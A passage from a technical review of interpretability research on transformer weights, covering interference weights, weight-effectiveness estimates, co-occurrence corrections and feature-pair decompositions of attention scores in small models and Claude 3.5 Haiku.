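The similarity score is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It is 0 if the heads read perpendicular subspaces and 1 if they read the same directions in the same proportions. Two random heads of this size would score about 128 / (768 + 128 + 1) = 0.143. Using W_OV W_OV^T instead compares what the heads write.

This measure counts directions in which the residual stream hardly varies. To correct for that, the researchers find the main axes along which the activations vary and scale W_OV along each axis by the size of the variation. Suppose head A reads axes 1 and 3 equally, and head B reads axes 2 and 3 equally. Without the correction, their overlap is 0.5. With it, the overlap falls to about 0.0001 if the activations vary a tenth as much along axis 3 as along the other two, and rises to 0.99 if they vary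 three times as much. The correction also changes the random baseline, so the researchers estimate it by simulation.

In the second layer, most heads overlapped about as much as random heads would, or slightly less in the subspaces they read from and slightly more in those they wrote to. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. The results suggest that the heads share a rule for where to attend but mostly copy different information, which would let the layer carry more information from recent tokens than one head could.

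### Large weights between features that never meet

Superposition also affects the virtual weights between components. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied large connections that seem meaningful but exist only because the model represents more features than it has dimensions. They explained models one prompt at a time, instead of reading the weights directly, mainly to avoid these interference weights.

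Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. The model's table of direct effects from the current token to the next has nearly 17 million entries, but they all come from only 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding, so training can't set each entry independently.

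The largest entry for the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the entry can only make the predictions worse. It usually does little harm because other paths in the model counteract it, but someone who sorted the table by size would see it first.

Size isn't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters and improve the predictions.

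To separate such cases, Turner and colleagues estimate how much each weight changes the model's predictions. For an entry w in an OV table, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of A² p (1 − p),

where A is the head's total attention to the source token and p is the probability of the output token. An entry of 4 that promotes a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008 under full attention. An entry of 1 that promotes a token with a probability of 10% has an effectiveness of 0.045, more than 5,000 times as much.

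The researchers also measured how the loss changes when they remove a weight, because a weight's effectiveness doesn't show whether it helps. The most effective weights nearly always helped, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. QK entries generally had smaller effects than weights that lead straight to the logits but followed the same pattern.

The model has 331 million virtual weights when written out in full with features in place of MLP neurons. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more. But about half of a random sample of weights helped at least slightly, so a reader would still have tens of millions to go through even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues think better features would reduce that number more than a better measure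 of importance would.

### Correcting weights by co-occurrence

Measuring effectiveness for every weight is too expensive in a large model. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a simpler correction, called expected residual attribution, which Turner and colleagues treat as an approximation to effectiveness. It multiplies each virtual weight by a statistic from a large sample of text:

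corrected weight = w × average of (source activation, counted only where the target is active).

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Each weight can be scaled by how often its two features are active together and how strongly the source is active when they are. A weight of 5 between features that never occur together then becomes 0, while a weight of 1 between features that are active together on 2% of tokens, with a source activation of 1, becomes 0.02. A variant gives more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active.

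The correction also discards some important connections. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two never appear together, so the correction sets the inhibitory weight between them to 0. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the second feature's activation would have been without that weight, which shows when removing it would switch the feature on.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

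Co-occurrence statistics can show which connections a model uses over many texts, but not why a head attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer that question by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. They use sparse autoencoders to write each residual vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. If f_i are the features at the destination with strengths a_i, and g_j are those at the source with strengths b_j, then

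score = Σ_ij a_i b_j (f_i^T W_QK g_j) + terms with biases and errors.

If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 terms between features. The researchers adjust the feature vectors for the normalization on that prompt, then sort the terms by size. The basic formula leaves out the dependence on position that rotary encoding would add.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about a visit to Aunt Sally and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

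Other heads act as previous-token heads on this prompt, carrying "Aunt" forward to "Sally". Their scores come mainly from first-name features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. These heads seem to attend based on content, but the analysis left out position, so we can't tell how much position contributed.

The pairs also show when a head attends based on more than one kind of match. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the feature for "Mary" matched the feature for "token after 'Mary'", and the features for aunts' names matched each other. The cross terms between the two kinds were weak. A single rank-one piece couldn't produce this pattern, so the head must use at least two.

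The formula explains a score but not the resulting attention. The bias and error terms can also hide part of the explanation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a similar approach with feature subspaces found from data and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained.

### What remains independent of the input

These methods all bring data back into the analysis, but at different points. In Kamath and colleagues' approach, the factor f_i^T W_QK g_j is the same in every text once the features are fixed. This makes it possible to build a QK table with features in place of tokens, which *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* tries to do with about 16,000 features in the middle of the model. But the features come from running the model on text, and a different set of features would give a different table.

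The interactions between the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found are also fixed after training. But the sign of an interaction depends on whether typical activations point along or against a part's reading direction, so the researchers determine the sign from data.

Some findings about heads need no data. Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that respond when two things agree, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others that respond when they disagree, such as "banana" and "red". When a prompt asked whether bananas are yellow, replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the agreement heads and mostly negative for the disagreement heads. A positive eigenvalue means that a head tends to match a direction with itself, so this difference is visible without any features. However,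 the researchers had already identified the heads from prompts, and they don't report whether searching for such eigenvalues would have found the heads.

Corrections based on co-occurrence depend most on the choice of text. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because that sequence never occurs in the training text, but it would improve predictions in a text that contained the sequence. The raw table shows how the model would respond to both kinds of text, while a corrected table discards combinations absent from its sample, even those that a new text might contain.
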